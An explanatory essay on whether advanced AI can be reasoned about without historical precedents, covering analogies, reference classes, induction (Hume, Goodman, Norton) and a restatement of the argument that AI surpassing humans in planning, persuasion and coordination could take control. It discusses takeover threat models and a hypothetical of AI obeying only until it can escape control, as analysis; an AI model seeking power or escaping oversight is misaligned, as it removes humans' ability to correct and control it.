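# Reasoning about advanced AI without historical precedents

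## What it means to reason about AI without precedents

To reason about advanced AI without precedents is to draw conclusions about future AI systems without treating any past event, technology or creature as a model for them. Advanced AI means systems able to do most cognitive work at or above the level of a human expert, including systems that nobody has built yet. People who argue about such systems usually compare them to the evolution of human intelligence, which no one directed, to the industrial revolution, to nuclear weapons, or to how humans came to decide the fate of other apes. An official who thinks of AI as the next electricity will expect it to spread slowly through the economy, while one who thinks of it as the next atomic bomb will want inspections. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review of AI metaphors, argues that such framings affect what policymakers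 put on their agenda and how well their laws then work.

Several writers, including some who fear AI and some who mostly do not, have come to distrust reasoning about AI from historical precedents. Even without deciding whether they are right, we can ask what someone who took their advice could still conclude.

### Five terms

A kitchen renovation is enough to explain the vocabulary. A couple want to know how long theirs will take. Their neighbor renovated hers last year, and the job took four months. Her kitchen is a precedent, a past case that somebody uses as evidence about a new one. (In arguments about AI the word has a narrower sense: a past case from outside AI that serves as evidence about how advanced AI will turn out.)

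The couple reason that their job should also take four months, because the two houses have the same floor plan and the same builder will do the work. This is an analogical argument, an inference that two cases alike in some respects are alike in another. Then one of them remembers that the neighbor left her plumbing where it was, but they want the sink on the other wall. That is a disanalogy, a difference between the cases that bears on the conclusion. The neighbor also has green tiles and they want white ones, but that difference is irrelevant because tile color doesn't affect the schedule.

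They can also ignore the neighbor and ask the builder for his records. The kitchens he has renovated in the past five years form a reference class, a set of past cases in which one can count how often something happened. If 30 of the 40 jobs ran late, the base rate of delay, meaning its frequency within the class, is 75 percent. Forecasters call this kind of estimate an outside view. An inside view starts from the details of the job, such as the number of cabinets and the plumber's calendar.

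But 9 of the 10 jobs in which the builder moved a sink ran late, compared with only 5 of the 12 on the couple's own street. Their kitchen belongs to all of these classes, so its chance of delay could be put at 75, 90 or about 42 percent, and we can't tell from the records which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it also affect people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief rather than frequencies.

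### The form of an analogical argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an argument that starts from known similarities between a source S and a target T, adds that S has a further feature Q, and concludes that T also has Q or a similar feature. The argument does not guarantee its conclusion, and the support its premises provide varies enormously. An engineer can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. At the weak extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and thought it not unreasonable that they too might have inhabitants.

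The two cases need not look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, gives the definition that cognitive scientists use, in which the same system of relations holds across two sets of elements whether or not the elements themselves are similar. The best-known ape comparison works like this. Nobody claims that a data center resembles a human being; the claim is that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, describes a version of it in order to criticize it. (Its "parameters" are the adjustable numbers that store what an AI model has learned.)

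| | Source: humans and chimpanzees | Target: AI systems and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains | An AI system could have at least three times the "brain size" of a human, counted in parameters |
| Inferred feature | Humans dominate chimpanzees | AI systems will dominate humans |

The philosopher Mary Hesse, who introduced tables of this kind, called the relations across the rows horizontal and those down a column vertical. The horizontal relations here are similarities. The argument depends on the vertical relation in the left-hand column, that a larger brain brings dominance, and it succeeds only if the same relation holds in the right-hand column.

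Barak writes that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to build one without the other. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity. Ratings put chess players roughly in order, but nobody can rank mathematicians that way because each of the best can prove theorems that the others cannot. Human ancestors improved at many skills together, but AI systems don't have to. These are all relevant disanalogies.

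According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for analogical inference, so no formula determines how much the differences between two cases should weaken an analogy. A rule that adds support for every likeness and subtracts some for every difference quickly fails. "Has the same color as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one color gather in groups is no reason to conclude that congruent lines do. Somebody has to judge which likenesses are relevant, and that takes knowledge of the subject. This is a problem for reasoning about advanced AI, since people turn to analogies because they lack that knowledge.

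### The case for dropping the comparisons

The demand to reason about AI without precedents is at least two decades old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the most prominent advocate of the view that AI is likely to destroy humanity, made it in an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He wrote that a proper outside view needs cases that are nearly repetitions of one another, and that people who offer looser analogies tend to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson replied that one could collect all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and called it unprecedented, then count how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had made up this class with the answer already in mind, and might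 as well have counted the predictions of people whose names end in N.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes over which past cases a new event should be compared with. In one online debate, a participant classed the Singularity (roughly, an explosive growth of machine intelligence) with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Hanson classed it with sudden accelerations of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The first class gives a base rate of zero, while the second implies that such transitions are rare but do happen.

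Barak is tired of articles announcing that AI is nothing new because it is just like some familiar thing, and he is equally suspicious of confident predictions based on such a likeness. One of his examples is the "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined for language models, which in their account stitch together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Barak grants that the phrase is literally true of the training objective, since engineers train these models to predict the next piece of text. By his calculation, the larger of two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was only slightly better at this, guessing the next piece of text with a probability of roughly 17.7 percent against 14 percent. Yet its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller version, a change that someone reasoning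 from the parrot metaphor would have missed. Barak uses metaphors in his own teaching, but he would restrict them to statements that one aspect of AI, or one type of system in one use, is like something else.

In January 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, went further and asked people to largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk. He had collected ten of them. Stuart Russell's was an alien species that humans invite to be their slaves, Geoffrey Hinton's was nuclear war, and Yudkowsky's was an unseen actress playing a part. Barnett's main complaint is that listeners mistake analogies for arguments, often because speakers intend them that way, and come to believe that somebody has a specific and credible model of how future AI will behave when no such model exists.

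Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He raises the same question about the comparison with evolution. Many writers argue that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who want other things, so training may likewise give AI goals its makers never intended. One could just as well compare training with what a single person learns in a lifetime, which would suggest a less bleak conclusion. Barnett concedes that the chimpanzee shows such misalignment is possible, but he says it gives no idea how likely misalignment is, and most of the argument is about likelihood.

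Barnett allows a past case to count as evidence only if it belongs to a reference class and the analyst has looked for every relevant member of that class, including the ones that evoke the wrong picture, and then counted them. Otherwise, he wants detailed arguments about AI itself.

Commenters criticized a passage in which Barnett sketched his own expectation that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles. One critic answered that this is how people talk about children, and that the passage reassures readers because they bring to it everything they know about raising them. An explicit comparison at least lets an opponent see what to attack. Barnett replied that he had labeled the passage as a picture and had never offered it as an argument, which is fair. The critic's worry still applies to less carefully labeled writing, because a person who deletes every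 explicit analogy may keep beliefs that only an analogy supported. Others doubted that anyone can think about a new subject without analogies.

Policy scholars mostly ask for better comparisons. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) uses the example of the printing press, which people may invoke to mean the scale of distribution, the damage to established authorities on knowledge or the speed of cultural change, each of which would call for different rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the many papers that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Those papers also list many differences: software is intangible while bombs are physical, AI has advanced at an unprecedented speed, and private companies lead its development, whereas states led the development of the bomb. Some of the scholars who make the comparison also raise what they call the n=1 problem, which is that the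 world has gone through the nuclear age only once, and a single case can't show how often an outcome would occur. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns against misclassifying AI and proposes treating AI systems as actors in society instead of as tools.

### The complaint that AI always gets an exemption

If any comparison can be answered by saying that AI is different, a skeptic may wonder what could ever count against a claim about AI. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a short pseudonymous post, raises this question from the other side of the debate. It goes through three arguments for calm and the usual reply to each.

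AgentMa says that people who defend the case that advanced AI will be hard to control dismiss contrary evidence by imagining a future system so powerful that the comparison breaks. When critics argue that humans can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, defenders reply that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power. When critics argue that AI need not single-mindedly optimize for anything, since humans and chimpanzees do not, defenders reply that enough intelligence will find things to optimize and ways around any obstacle. Critics also argue that current systems show no recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a loop, because the supply of computing hardware limits progress. Defenders reply that a smarter system will get around that limit too.

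The post names three moves that protect a belief from any observation. The first, reference-class escape, treats superintelligence as outside every sample of past cases. The second, capability as universal solvent, assumes that enough intelligence can remove any bottleneck. The third, disanalogy on demand, relies on the imagined system being vague enough to differ from past cases in whatever way the argument needs. AgentMa thinks this protection is why informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50. Historians with full archives still cannot agree on what ended slavery, and the post argues that armchair prediction of something unprecedented should do worse.

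Arguments that exempt AI from historical patterns are easy to find. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk into chains of premises, reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that earlier mistakes are no guide here, because people could recover from those but could not try again after an existential catastrophe. The post *AI is not normal technology* argues that the change AI brings could be slow and still "categorically different" from earlier technological transitions.

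A reader, Vivek S, replied to AgentMa that the history of other technologies is a guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. He thinks it is weak evidence about whether AI will automate all cognitive work, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so than electricity or television had. For questions about human disempowerment, he sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking. Another reply, under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, came from an account called Luci that described itself as an autonomous AI agent. Luci pointed out that if nobody can be confident that AI falls outside a reference class, nobody can be confident that it belongs in one either, which leaves wide uncertainty.

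### The methods that remain

Giving up all precedents would mean setting aside comparisons with chimpanzees, the bomb and coerced populations, as well as the record of failed prophecies. How far this refusal should extend is open to dispute. The strictest version runs into the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones.

The method that needs the least information is an ignorance prior, a probability assignment meant to represent having no relevant information. Reasoning from physical and economic limits requires a little more, such as knowing how much energy a computation takes. One can also ask what an agent would do in pursuit of almost any goal, or what companies and governments will do when each fears that a rival will build advanced AI first. Other evidence comes from measured trends in what AI systems can do and from experiments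 on current models, whose results may or may not apply to later ones. A quantitative forecast combines several of these inputs into one probability, even for an event like human extinction through AI, which arguably belongs to no reference class. Someone who trusts no forecast can still choose between actions by comparing their worst possible outcomes.

For each of these methods, we can ask whether it yields a probability, a limit, or nothing usable, and whether it rests on a comparison after all. The second question is harder to answer because, as Barnett's critics noticed, a premise can be a hidden analogy, meaning that it looks like logic, theory or measurement but people believe it only because of a comparison with another case.

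A forecast about AI can depend on historical precedents even when it starts from a mathematical formula. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes an example called semi-informative priors, which the researcher Tom Davidson used in 2021 to estimate when AI might match humans across the board. The method needs no estimate of the brain's computing power and no trend in the size of models. It starts from Laplace's law of succession, a formula for the chance that the next attempt succeeds after a run of failures. The formula needs a chance of success for the first attempt and a decision about what counts as an attempt, and the method draws its base rates from a reference class of past efforts to develop other transformative technologies.

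## Deciding how strict the rejection should be

Someone reasoning about advanced AI without precedents still has to define what counts as one. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether AI will do most office work within twenty years, but refuses to consider how long factories took to adopt electric motors. She might still want to use the principle that firms buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists learned from markets unrelated to AI. She might also want to use test results from recent language models, which are not the systems she is asking about.

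Under loose rejection, she may use general laws from any field, such as the price principle, but she may not use past cases from outside AI, such as the electric motors, as models of how AI will turn out. Under moderate rejection, she may use only mathematics, physics and observations of AI systems and the people who develop them, so she can't use the price principle either. Strict rejection forbids every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, even within AI. She could report how well last year's models did on a test, but she could not conclude anything about next year's.

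| Input | Loose rejection | Moderate rejection | Strict rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical law | Yes | Yes | Only as a summary of past measurements |
| Economics | General laws, but not the history of a particular industry | Theorems, and facts about AI companies | Theorems |
| AI's own record | Yes | Yes | Only as a description of the past |
| Human behavior | General findings, but not particular episodes | Only the conduct of AI developers | Only as a description of the past |

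Economic theorems can be used in every column because they are mathematics, but they apply to real firms only with the added observation that firms behave roughly as the theorems assume.

### Hume's problem

An argument that the philosopher David Hume published in 1739 suggests that anyone who rejects precedents on principle may end up with strict rejection, even though it sounds excessive. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains the argument with Hume's example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf that looks like it to do the same. This inference is inductive because it goes from observed cases to unobserved ones.

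Hume asked what reasoning takes us from the old loaves to the new one. That reasoning seems to need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. We can't prove this principle by pure reasoning, because a proof would show that denying it is contradictory, and we can imagine without contradiction that the next loaf is poisonous. Experience can't establish it either, because to conclude from nature's having been uniform so far that it will stay uniform, we would have to assume the principle itself.

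Hume accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to custom. Someone who has often found flame and heat together, he argued, can't help expecting heat from the next flame. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

The same argument applies to language models. Every widely used model so far has sometimes stated falsehoods, and most people expect the next one to do so too. If Hume is right, that expectation is no better or worse founded than the one about bread, since nothing in his argument is specific to AI. An analyst who rejects precedents because the future may not resemble the past has therefore rejected far more than she intended. She can't predict whether a superhuman AI would be dangerous or safe, or even that the world's data centers will still be running tomorrow. She can still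 prove theorems about what a program will compute, but she has no grounds for expecting a physical computer to execute the program correctly.

### Sixteen sequences and a strange color

Henderson notes that Hume's argument leaves open the possibility of proving a weaker claim, that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us. The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show how hard such a proof is to find.

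Suppose a company releases four AI models in turn, and each either passes or fails a safety test, so there are 16 possible sequences of results. One program always predicts that the fourth result will repeat the third, and a rival always predicts the opposite. Any first three results can be followed by a pass or a fail, so each program is right about one of the two sequences that begin that way, and about 8 of the 16 overall. A program that ignores the data and always predicts a pass is also right about 8. If all the sequences are equally likely, no method of learning from the first three results does better than guessing.

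The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all the sequences are equally likely. This treats each result as the toss of a fair coin, and past tosses don't help predict the next one. Somebody who thinks test results are more orderly than that can give more weight to sequences in which the results stay the same, and then the first program will do better than its rival. But she needs a reason for her weights, and if she takes it from past experience, her reasoning is circular in the way Hume described. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), which examines the theorems for programs that learn from labeled examples, draws on the philosophical literature about Hume's problem of induction.

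Even a reasoner who assumes that patterns continue must decide which patterns. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if somebody examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. An emerald first examined after *t* will be green if the first pattern continues, but blue if the second does.

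We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all other things if they are green, would have to define our word "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen". For them, our word would be the one with a time in its definition. Goodman's answer was to prefer predicates (roughly, descriptive terms) that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. He called a hypothesis projectible if past cases support it and its predicates are better entrenched than those of any conflicting hypothesis.

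This answer is awkward for someone trying to avoid precedents. Many of the words people use about AI, such as "wants", "understands" and "deceives", are entrenched because people have long applied them to one another and to animals. An analyst who trusts these words because they are entrenched is again using human beings as a model.

Some disputes about AI have the same form as the dispute about emeralds. Suppose that every AI system so far had obeyed its operators. One person concludes that AI systems obey, and another that they obey until they can escape control and then disobey. The record would fit both claims equally well. The second claim is more reasonable than "grue", even though it looks like the kind of exemption that AgentMa complained about, because the ability to escape might well affect whether a system obeys, while the date has no effect on an emerald. We need some idea of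 why systems obey to see this, and a tally of past cases doesn't give us one.

### Whether today's models are precedents too

A critic of moderate rejection can accept all this and still object to where it draws the line. People reject the chimpanzee comparison because nobody knows how much the differences between the cases matter. But future systems may also differ from today's models in size, training and ability, and nobody knows how much those differences matter either. If calling advanced AI "unprecedented" is enough to rule out the chimpanzee comparison, it should also rule out using any current model as evidence about a much more capable successor.

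The usual reply is that some inferences extrapolate further than others. A doctor can doubt that a drug trial on mice tells her much about her patients without doubting a trial on patients in the next city. Similarly, someone could reject distant cases such as apes and empires but keep closer ones such as last year's AI models.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it needs an account of what makes a case near. Overall resemblance isn't enough, just as counting similarities isn't enough to judge an analogy. The two versions of GPT-3 that Barak compared differed in little except size, yet only the larger one could subtract reliably. Patients in the next city are a good guide to the doctor's own patients because their bodies process the drug in the same way, even if their incomes and accents differ.

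### Norton's material theory of induction

The philosopher of science John Norton develops this thought into a general account in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), where he compares two inferences. One is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first after measuring a few samples, and nobody should rely on the second.

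Norton explains the difference with a fact about chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls the fact that supports an inductive inference its material postulate, and he holds that every good induction has one. The inference about bismuth is still risky, because a few elements, such as sulfur, come in forms with different melting points. A fact about elements supports inferences only about elements, which is why Norton says that "all induction is local."

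This is why Norton gives up on the Uniformity Principle. Nature is uniform in some respects and irregular in most, so the principle is false if it says that nature is uniform in general and too vague to use if it says only that nature is uniform in some respects. Once we name the respects, we have stated a particular fact about one part of the world. Norton thinks the preference for the simplest curve through a set of data points also depends on particular facts, since what counts as simple depends on the process that produced the data.

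He also denies that probability theory can do without such facts. Suppose we give a 50 percent chance to the hypothesis that all swans are white, and then see a white swan. How much this should raise the probability depends on how common we think white swans would be if the hypothesis were false. The probability rises to about 53 percent if 90 percent of swans would still be white, and to about 91 percent if only 10 percent would be. The formula for updating probabilities doesn't determine how common we should assume white swans would be.

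One advantage of Norton's account is that it gives someone who doubts an induction something to investigate. They can check whether bismuth is an element, whereas they can't do much to check whether "some, therefore all" is a reliable form of inference. Before Lavoisier and modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample, and chemists became better at induction by learning more chemistry. Such knowledge can also support conclusions that have no precedent. Astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to disturb the orbit of Uranus. No planet had been discovered by calculation before.

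The theory gives the two sides something more definite to argue about in the case of AI. The term "advanced AI" groups systems by what they can do, not how they are built, which makes it more like "wax" than "bismuth". Conclusions about all AI drawn from chess programs and chatbots are therefore fragile. Language models that one company trains by one method are a better candidate for a uniform class, but someone would still have to find the fact that makes them alike in the property at issue. Nobody has established such a fact for, say, whether a model will come to pursue its own goals.

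On the other hand, Norton's account does not rule out cases from outside AI. The chimpanzee comparison would be good evidence if it were a fact that greater intelligence brings dominance to any animal or machine that has it. Barak would deny this, because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity. That disagreement is about intelligence, and excluding apes because they are not AI would not settle it.

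### The regress and the arch

Norton's critics ask where the supporting facts come from. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike. That induction needs a supporting fact too, which somebody must also have learned by induction. In 2003 Norton thought this chain was harmless and might end in plain facts of experience. Samir Okasha objected that this gives up the theory, because if plain experience can justify a conclusion about the unobserved, some inductions don't need a supporting fact. Thomas Kelly argued that just before her first induction, a person knows only her observations and what follows from them by logic, and none of that is general enough to support the induction.

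Norton (2014) replies in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* that nobody knows whether there ever was a first induction. Early humans probably did not separate inference from hunch, hearsay and memory. He also doubts that anyone has purely observational knowledge, since even reporting that a ball is red requires knowing in general what balls and red things are.

His main reply is that the critics picture knowledge as a tower, in which each stone rests only on the stones below it. He thinks mature science is more like an arch, whose stones hold one another up. Newton showed that the nearly fixed elliptical orbits of the planets imply that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Astronomers use that law when they choose an ellipse over other curves to fit the observed positions of Venus. Each claim supports the other, and both also have support from elsewhere.

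Critics can fairly object that an arch of mutually supporting claims is still circular. Norton accepts that the chains of support may spread until they take in all of science, but he sees this as a sign of strength. In a later book, he adds that if he is wrong and the regress remains, his theory fares no worse than any other account of induction. The debate continues in de Grefte's *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, which examines Norton's solution critically and recalls that C. D. Broad called the problem of justifying induction "the scandal of philosophy".

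For AI, I think the more important limitation is that Norton makes his claim about *mature* science. He says that while a science is still developing, scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to support an induction, and look for evidence for the hypothesis later. Much reasoning about future AI is at this stage. For example, a researcher who assumes that larger models will keep the dispositions of smaller ones is relying on a provisional hypothesis, and she still needs to find evidence for it.

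*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, describes another objection to his theory. Kelly and Richard Dawid look for inductions that seem reasonable even though the reasoner has no background knowledge of local facts. If such inductions exist, an analyst who has no idea how language models work can still learn something from the models' record, but if Norton is right, she must first find out what makes the models alike.

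### Whether physical laws are precedents

Moderate rejection allows arguments from physics but not from the history of technology. Yet physicists learned their laws from pendulums, planets and gases, none of which is an AI system. In Norton's example, we infer that the morning star and the evening star are one planet, which keeps moving when we can't see it. Newton's mechanics supports this inference because it implies that planets move along continuous paths. But people learned Newton's mechanics itself by induction from particular bodies and their motions. So if we can't reason from past cases outside AI, it seems we can't use physics either.

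Goodman's work offers one way of separating laws from precedents. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim about copper "lawlike", which means that its instances support it and that it applies to cases that never arise. If the stone in my hand had been copper, it would have conducted electricity. But even if every man in the room is a third son, it doesn't follow that a stranger would have been one if he had walked in.

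The claim that important technologies need decades to spread through an economy might be like the claim about copper or like the claim about third sons, and we can't tell which from its grammar. To find out, we would have to know why earlier technologies took so long to spread and whether the same causes will act on AI.

Physical laws also apply to AI more directly than precedents do. A computer chip is a material object, so conservation of energy applies to it whether or not it resembles the objects used to test the law. The chimpanzee argument requires a judgment about resemblance, because an AI system is neither a human nor an ape.

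This difference is real, but a determined arguer can get around it by restating the precedent as a law, "more intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones", and treating AI as one more instance. Loose rejection is especially vulnerable to this because it allows general laws from any field. But restating the precedent adds no evidence for it. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy on an enormous variety of things, including many where a failure would have been easy to notice, whereas humans and chimpanzees are a single case. Scholars of nuclear weapons have the same n=1 problem.

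So moderate rejection is unstable if it excludes claims because they come from outside AI. It is much easier to defend as a rough way to select claims that people have tested widely and that apply to AI without anyone having to judge how similar AI is to something else. But that standard would also admit some economics. Economists have confirmed in many markets that buyers usually want less of something when its price rises, and computing power has a price. A moderate reasoner who accepts this has moved some way toward loose rejection.

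She does have a reason to be more careful with economics than with physics. Unlike the energy a chip uses, economic regularities depend on what people need and do, and advanced AI might change both. For example, a pattern in wages that economists found when every firm needed human workers may disappear if firms stop needing them.

But this reason also counts against using AI's own record, which moderate rejection allows as readily as physics. Particular companies produced that record, with particular methods and budgets and mostly human researchers, and any of these could change. Evidence from today's models is often the best we have, but being about AI doesn't make it reliable. Anyone who extrapolates from it should be able to say which fact they expect to stay the same.

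## Checking an argument for a hidden analogy

The chimpanzee argument is openly an analogy, but other arguments depend on an unstated comparison. A reader can look for one in four steps.

1. Write the argument as numbered premises, including any that its author left out.
2. Beside each premise, note what supports it: a proof, a physical law, a measurement on AI systems, or another case.
3. If the support is another case, cross that case out and ask whether any reason to believe the premise remains.
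4. Put a rival case in its place, one that fits the wording of the premise equally well, and see whether the conclusion changes.

The couple planning a kitchen can try this on two claims. The first is that the job will take four months because the neighbor's did. If they cross out the neighbor, they have no reason left to believe it, and if they replace her with a friend whose kitchen took nine months, the estimate more than doubles. The second claim is that the job will take at least a week because new plaster needs a week to dry before anyone can paint it. They may have learned this from the neighbor too, but the check concerns what supports a claim, and this one depends on the plaster's drying time, not on her kitchen.

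### Three uses of a comparison

Some comparisons only suggest a hypothesis. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post *Failure By Analogy* describes an inventor who sees birds fly by flapping their wings and decides that flapping wings are worth trying in a flying machine. The comparison is harmless as long as the inventor treats the idea as a guess and tests it.

Other comparisons only illustrate a point that the writer has argued separately. In the debate under Barnett's post, one AI researcher said he hardly relied on analogies, and another answered that one of the first researcher's own posts was full of them. The first replied that he had used the comparisons for convenience and could restate every one in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. If he can, a reader could cross out the comparisons without weakening his argument.

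In the third use, the conclusion depends on the analogy. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. This argument fails the check. Its author could repair it by directly defending a principle, such as that governments should regulate any technology likely to do more harm than good, and using cigarettes only as an illustration.

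### The argument from greater intelligence

A common argument holds that humans could not control an AI more intelligent than themselves, because less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calls this the second species argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith as people who have discussed it favorably. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has three premises, which in slightly simpler words are:

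1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if another "species" with abilities superior to ours appears, humans will lose control over the future.
3. AI will be that species.

The first premise is about animals, so evidence about animals is the right kind to support it. Measurements of AI can support the third. The second is a general claim about intelligence and control, and its "therefore" shows that it rests on the first, which describes how one species came to dominate the rest. Without that history, nothing in the list connects superior ability with control.

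Counterexamples are easy to find. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, and that calculators do sums better than any human without being dominant. Powerful countries control weaker ones to some degree but don't wipe them out, and most colonized countries eventually gained independence.

A defender can answer that elephants and beetles hardly compete. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes one person who predicts conflict only where two species want the same thing and just one can have it. This is a reasonable answer, but it adds a condition that the original argument lacked, and the defender now has to show that AI systems and humans will meet it.

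In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) takes the whole argument that AI threatens human existence and replaces AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of humanity, and they can do things far beyond any individual. The argument should therefore predict that they will destroy us, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. Corporations may be safer because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough to pose the same threat. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

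### What is left without the animals

To restate the argument without apes or ants, we need a reason why intelligence brings control. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers one: an agent that becomes better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take over important resources and institutions. With that reason, the argument becomes:

1. AI systems will become better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination.
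2. An agent that is better at these things can take control from one that is worse, even if the other starts with more money, legal authority and physical force.
3. AI systems will use this ability to take control.

The third premise depends on what AI systems will want. Its defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. Most of Grace's objections to the step from intelligence to power concern the second premise.

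She doubts that individual intelligence made humans powerful. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he has knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over generations. On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than any person could buy more of the technology that everybody else can buy, but it would not have better technology of its own. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, and the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not let them finish right away.

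Grace doesn't think this settles the matter in humanity's favor. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another, so they may be better placed to compete than a comparison of individual minds suggests. But much of a person's power comes from being a citizen, an employee or an owner, and humans may deny AI systems those positions. If companies own the systems and keep what they earn, the systems won't grow rich by working.

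Her next objection uses no historical case. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more of everything else. On one theory, whoever has more control now will tend to have an even greater share later, which favors David. On a second theory, Charlotte's share will grow until she overtakes him. Humans start with nearly all the money and legal authority, so the argument about AI depends on the second theory, which Grace knows of no reason to believe.

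She also gives evidence from human society. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These are precedents too, and an argument that used them to conclude that AI will not take control would fail the check, because AI systems may differ from Mensa members by much more than Mensa members differ from their neighbors. The examples still work as rival cases, which only need to show that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control.

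Several of her remaining objections are questions about quantity:

- **Room for improvement.** Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than humans do. We don't know how many of the skills that bring power are like this, although Grace guesses that most leave a lot of room.
- **Human tools.** An AI agent would compete with people who have AI tools of their own, so its advantage may be smaller than a comparison with unaided people suggests.
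- **Amount of work.** AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. It also matters how much of their work serves their own goals.

Without the analogy, the remaining claim is that humans would probably lose control if AI systems did most of the world's cognitive work, did it much better than people with tools, directed enough of it toward gaining power, and could turn that skill into power faster than humans could use their existing advantages to stop them. We can investigate each condition without referring to apes. This claim is much weaker than the original, which inferred loss of control directly from greater intelligence. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly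 likely.

AI Impacts also lists an argument called "loss of control via inferiority", which starts from AI systems becoming much more competent than humans at making decisions. It illustrates the argument with Henry VI of England, who became king as a baby, since a child monarch may hold official power and still find it hard to act in his own interests. The example is only an illustration if the reader has been given other reasons to accept the argument. Otherwise the argument relies on the analogy. Shareholders often know far less about a business than its managers do, but they can still dismiss the managers. Anyone who believes that formal power won't help humans needs a reason to think our position will be closer to the king's than to the shareholders'.

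### Surface analogies and deep causes

The restated argument explains how intelligence could produce control instead of relying on a resemblance between AI and humans. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, recommends this kind of change. He thinks people who call their program intelligent because it has a network of "neurons" like the brain's make a mistake similar to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground brings rain, because two things that share one property need not share another.

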